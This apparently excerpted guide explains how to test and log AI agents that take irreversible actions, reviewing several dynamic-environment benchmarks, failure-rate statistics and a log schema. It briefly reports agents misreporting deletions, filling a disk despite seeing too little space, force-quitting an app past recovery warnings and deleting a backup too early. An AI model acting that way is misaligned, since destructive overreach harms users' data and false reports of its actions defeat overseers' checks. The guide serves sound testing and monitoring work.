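The tester should score each run from the provider's records, because an agent may report a deletion that never happened or omit one that did. The score should also count every unsafe action. If the agent deletes the wrong volume and then restores it, the final state looks fine, but the same mistake might be permanent on another volume.

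### Benchmarks that change the environment

Several public benchmarks change something while the agent works. Their designs are worth copying, but the benchmarks can't replace a test on the deployer's own systems.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a simulated phone with 12 apps and a clock that keeps running while the model reasons. In one task, the agent arranges to view a property with the user's friend and has to update the calendar if the friend suggests another time. On tasks that require adapting to such changes, the best model succeeded 42.1% of the time. On tasks with deadlines, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 0%, but it scored 34.4% when its reasoning used up no simulated time. A deployer can run the same comparison to find out how many failures come from delay. The scores are for 2025 models, so they are a poor guide to current ones.

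*D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 152 tasks on Android phones, with and without interruptions such as low-battery warnings, permission requests and app crashes. Software triggers each interruption when certain words appear on the screen, so it arrives at the same stage of the task however fast the agent works. In one run, an app crashed after GPT-4o had typed a search term. The agent reopened the app and pressed the search button without retyping the term, probably because its history showed that it had already typed it.

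The *D-GARA* results also show why each condition needs repeated runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 122 tasks without interruptions and 104 with them, but only 90 under both conditions. The net loss of 18 tasks therefore combines 32 losses and 14 gains. A low-battery warning is unlikely to help an agent, so most of the gains were probably due to chance, as were some of the losses. Running the tasks twice without interruptions would show how much the results vary on their own.

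Agents can often dismiss an interruption and carry on. In tests by Chen and colleagues, one small model's success rate on tasks it could normally solve was 96.2% when it could close the interrupting message, but 41.3% when it had to install an update and find its way back. A test that contains only dismissible pop-ups will therefore overstate how well an agent recovers.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealGUINoise*, tested a wider range of disturbances. They ran seven agents on 207 web and phone tasks, three times on normal screens and three times with disturbances such as slow loading, incoming calls and misleading labels. Timing problems, such as delays and interruptions, reduced task completion by 35.3% relative to normal screens, while changes to the screen's appearance reduced it by 16.0%.

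These three benchmarks use fairly short tasks. In *OSWorld 2.0*, the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. New information arrives partway through 10 of its 108 tasks. In a purchasing task, for example, a manager changes the budget and the approved supplier in a team chat while the agent is filling in the order form. The screen keeps moving in 6 tasks, which may overlap with those 10.

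When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. According to Epoch AI, a task counts as fully completed only if the agent passes every checkpoint, and tasks average about 27 checkpoints. Steel.dev's leaderboard now lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7%, but that run used modified tasks and grading, so the results aren't directly comparable. The partial score, which gives credit for each checkpoint passed, rose from 54.8% to 77.9% between the same two runs. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which took about 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took about 75 minutes.

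These totals are of little use for judging how newer models handle changes, because nothing changes in most of the tasks. On the ten tasks with new information, one of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had a partial score of about 45%, and the other had about 46%.

### None of them scores irreversible harm separately

None of these four benchmarks gives a rate of irreversible harm, such as deleted data. *RealGUINoise* comes closest. For each task, people listed unsafe actions and consequences in advance, and a model then judged whether each run had avoided them. In a pilot, the model's judgments of safety matched people's 97.2% of the time. With disturbances, the share of safe runs fell from 98.6% to 78.6% for Anthropic's computer-use agent and from 100% to 54.3% for the phone agent AppAgent. But the benchmark scores each run only as safe or unsafe, so it doesn't distinguish reversible from irreversible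 harm.

Wu and colleagues also count a task as completed if any of its three runs succeeds. An agent that succeeds in half its runs would then complete 87.5% of tasks. This measure is misleading for irreversible actions because a deployed agent gets only one attempt at deleting the right volume. If 5% of runs are unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe run in three is about 14%.

*Gaia2* compares every action that changes something with a human-written list, so an extra or incorrect change makes the run fail. However, deleting the wrong contact counts the same as ordering a taxi too late. *D-GARA* checks only whether the final screen matches the goal, and allows temporary mistakes.

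*OSWorld 2.0* includes separate safety checks on some tasks. One tests whether the agent corrupted, overwrote or deleted documents that it should have left intact, but the result doesn't affect the completion score. The paper describes individual side effects but doesn't report how often agents failed each check. In one case, an agent saw that the disk had about 398 MB left and downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, which filled it. In another, an agent repeatedly force-quit LibreOffice and ignored its document recovery warnings.

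A deployer can fill this gap by recording each unsafe action's class, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible), and estimated loss. Ten overwritten files with backups and one deleted database without one should appear as separate results.

### What zero failures prove

Suppose an agent takes no unsafe actions in *n* independent runs. If its true failure rate is *r*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *r* at which that chance falls to 5%:

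(1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 150 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 2%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the tester needs about 4,700 runs to support the same claim.

Only runs that could have gone wrong in the relevant way should count toward *n*. If the agent had a false belief in 50 of 150 runs and never acted on it, the upper bound on the rate of acting on false beliefs is about 6%. Repeated runs of the same task may also not be independent. If a tester runs 15 tasks ten times each, and the agent gets the same result every time it repeats a task, the 150 runs contain only as much information as 15. With no failures, the upper bound is then about 18%.

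Even after 3,000 independent runs, a tester can't be certain of anything about real use unless they drew those runs at random from real use. Benchmark designers don't choose tasks this way. A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, and *D-GARA*'s designers made 42.8% of its interruptions network-related. In DynWeb, every page changes while the agent is planning. Such tests can overstate how often changes happen and still leave out an unusual setting that would cause a loss.

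A deployer can estimate how often the agent will act wrongly in real use by measuring how often its beliefs are false there and multiplying by the failure rate from the test. Suppose 2% of planned deletions in the logs rest on a false belief, and in tests the agent acts on at most 2% of false beliefs. Then the agent would wrongly carry out at most about 0.04% of planned deletions, or 4 in 10,000. This estimate holds only if the false beliefs in the test are about as hard to detect as the real ones.

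It is better to test the agent on a random sample of real requests before giving it permission to delete anything. The agent proposes each deletion, the harness blocks it, and somebody who knows the system judges whether it would have been correct. The count of correct and incorrect proposals should start again after a change to the model, the prompt or the tools, because each can change how often the agent fails.

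### What to log so that a failure can be traced

Once the agent is in use, the harness should log five things for every action that could do lasting damage. An entry for the storage volume might read:

- Observation: at 14:32:05, the provider listed no running services for `vol-83c1`.
- Premise: no running service uses the volume.
- Check: at 16:31:10, after approval, the harness repeated the query and again found none.
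- Object: volume `vol-83c1` in the company's main account.
- Result: at 16:31:11, the provider confirmed the deletion.

At 02:00 the next morning, `nightly-export` fails because its volume is gone. The log shows that the belief about running services wasn't stale, because the harness had checked it a second before the deletion. The belief was true, since the job wasn't running at 16:31, but it was too narrow. Checking even closer to the deletion wouldn't have helped. The harness also needs to check for recent writes.

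Other failures leave different traces when an investigator compares the log with the provider's own record of changes.

| What the records show | Likely problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| No observation supports the premise | Unverified belief | Require a check before this kind of action |
| The premise was true when observed but became false before the action | Stale belief | Check later, or attach the condition to the command |
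| An earlier observation contradicted the premise | Ignored evidence | Make the harness enforce the result of the check |
| The check passed although the premise was already false | Faulty check | Correct its query or permissions |
| The harness checked one object and acted on another | Wrong binding | Use the same ID for both steps |

Timestamps need to be precise to the second or better, and the harness should record any difference between its clock and the provider's. It should also save the original observation, because a model-written summary may leave out the line that contradicted the premise.

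The premise is the hardest log entry to get right, because the harness can reliably log only the preconditions that its own rules require. For any other premise, the harness should save the model's exact input, because an investigator needs that input to rerun the step with one fact changed.

The result recorded in the log should describe the action's actual effect. In one example from Wang and colleagues' study of long tasks, somebody renames database columns while an agent is working, and the agent keeps writing queries for the old layout. Some of these queries can return wrong answers without an error, so a log entry of "succeeded" would not show the failure. Investigators should also be able to assign a failure more than one cause, as that study does. Some losses involve no false belief about the surroundings. In another of the study's examples, an agent moving a database deletes the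 backup before the transfer finishes because it planned the steps in the wrong order.

The harness should log the actions it stops as well as those it allows, and note whether each stop turned out to be right. Otherwise the deployer can't calculate a false alarm rate. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the log, and the harness should remove passwords and access tokens before saving it.

Each failure can then become a new test, run with a correct record, a false record and no record. The deployer should keep these tests separate from the random sample of real requests, because they come from known failures and would distort the estimated failure rate.
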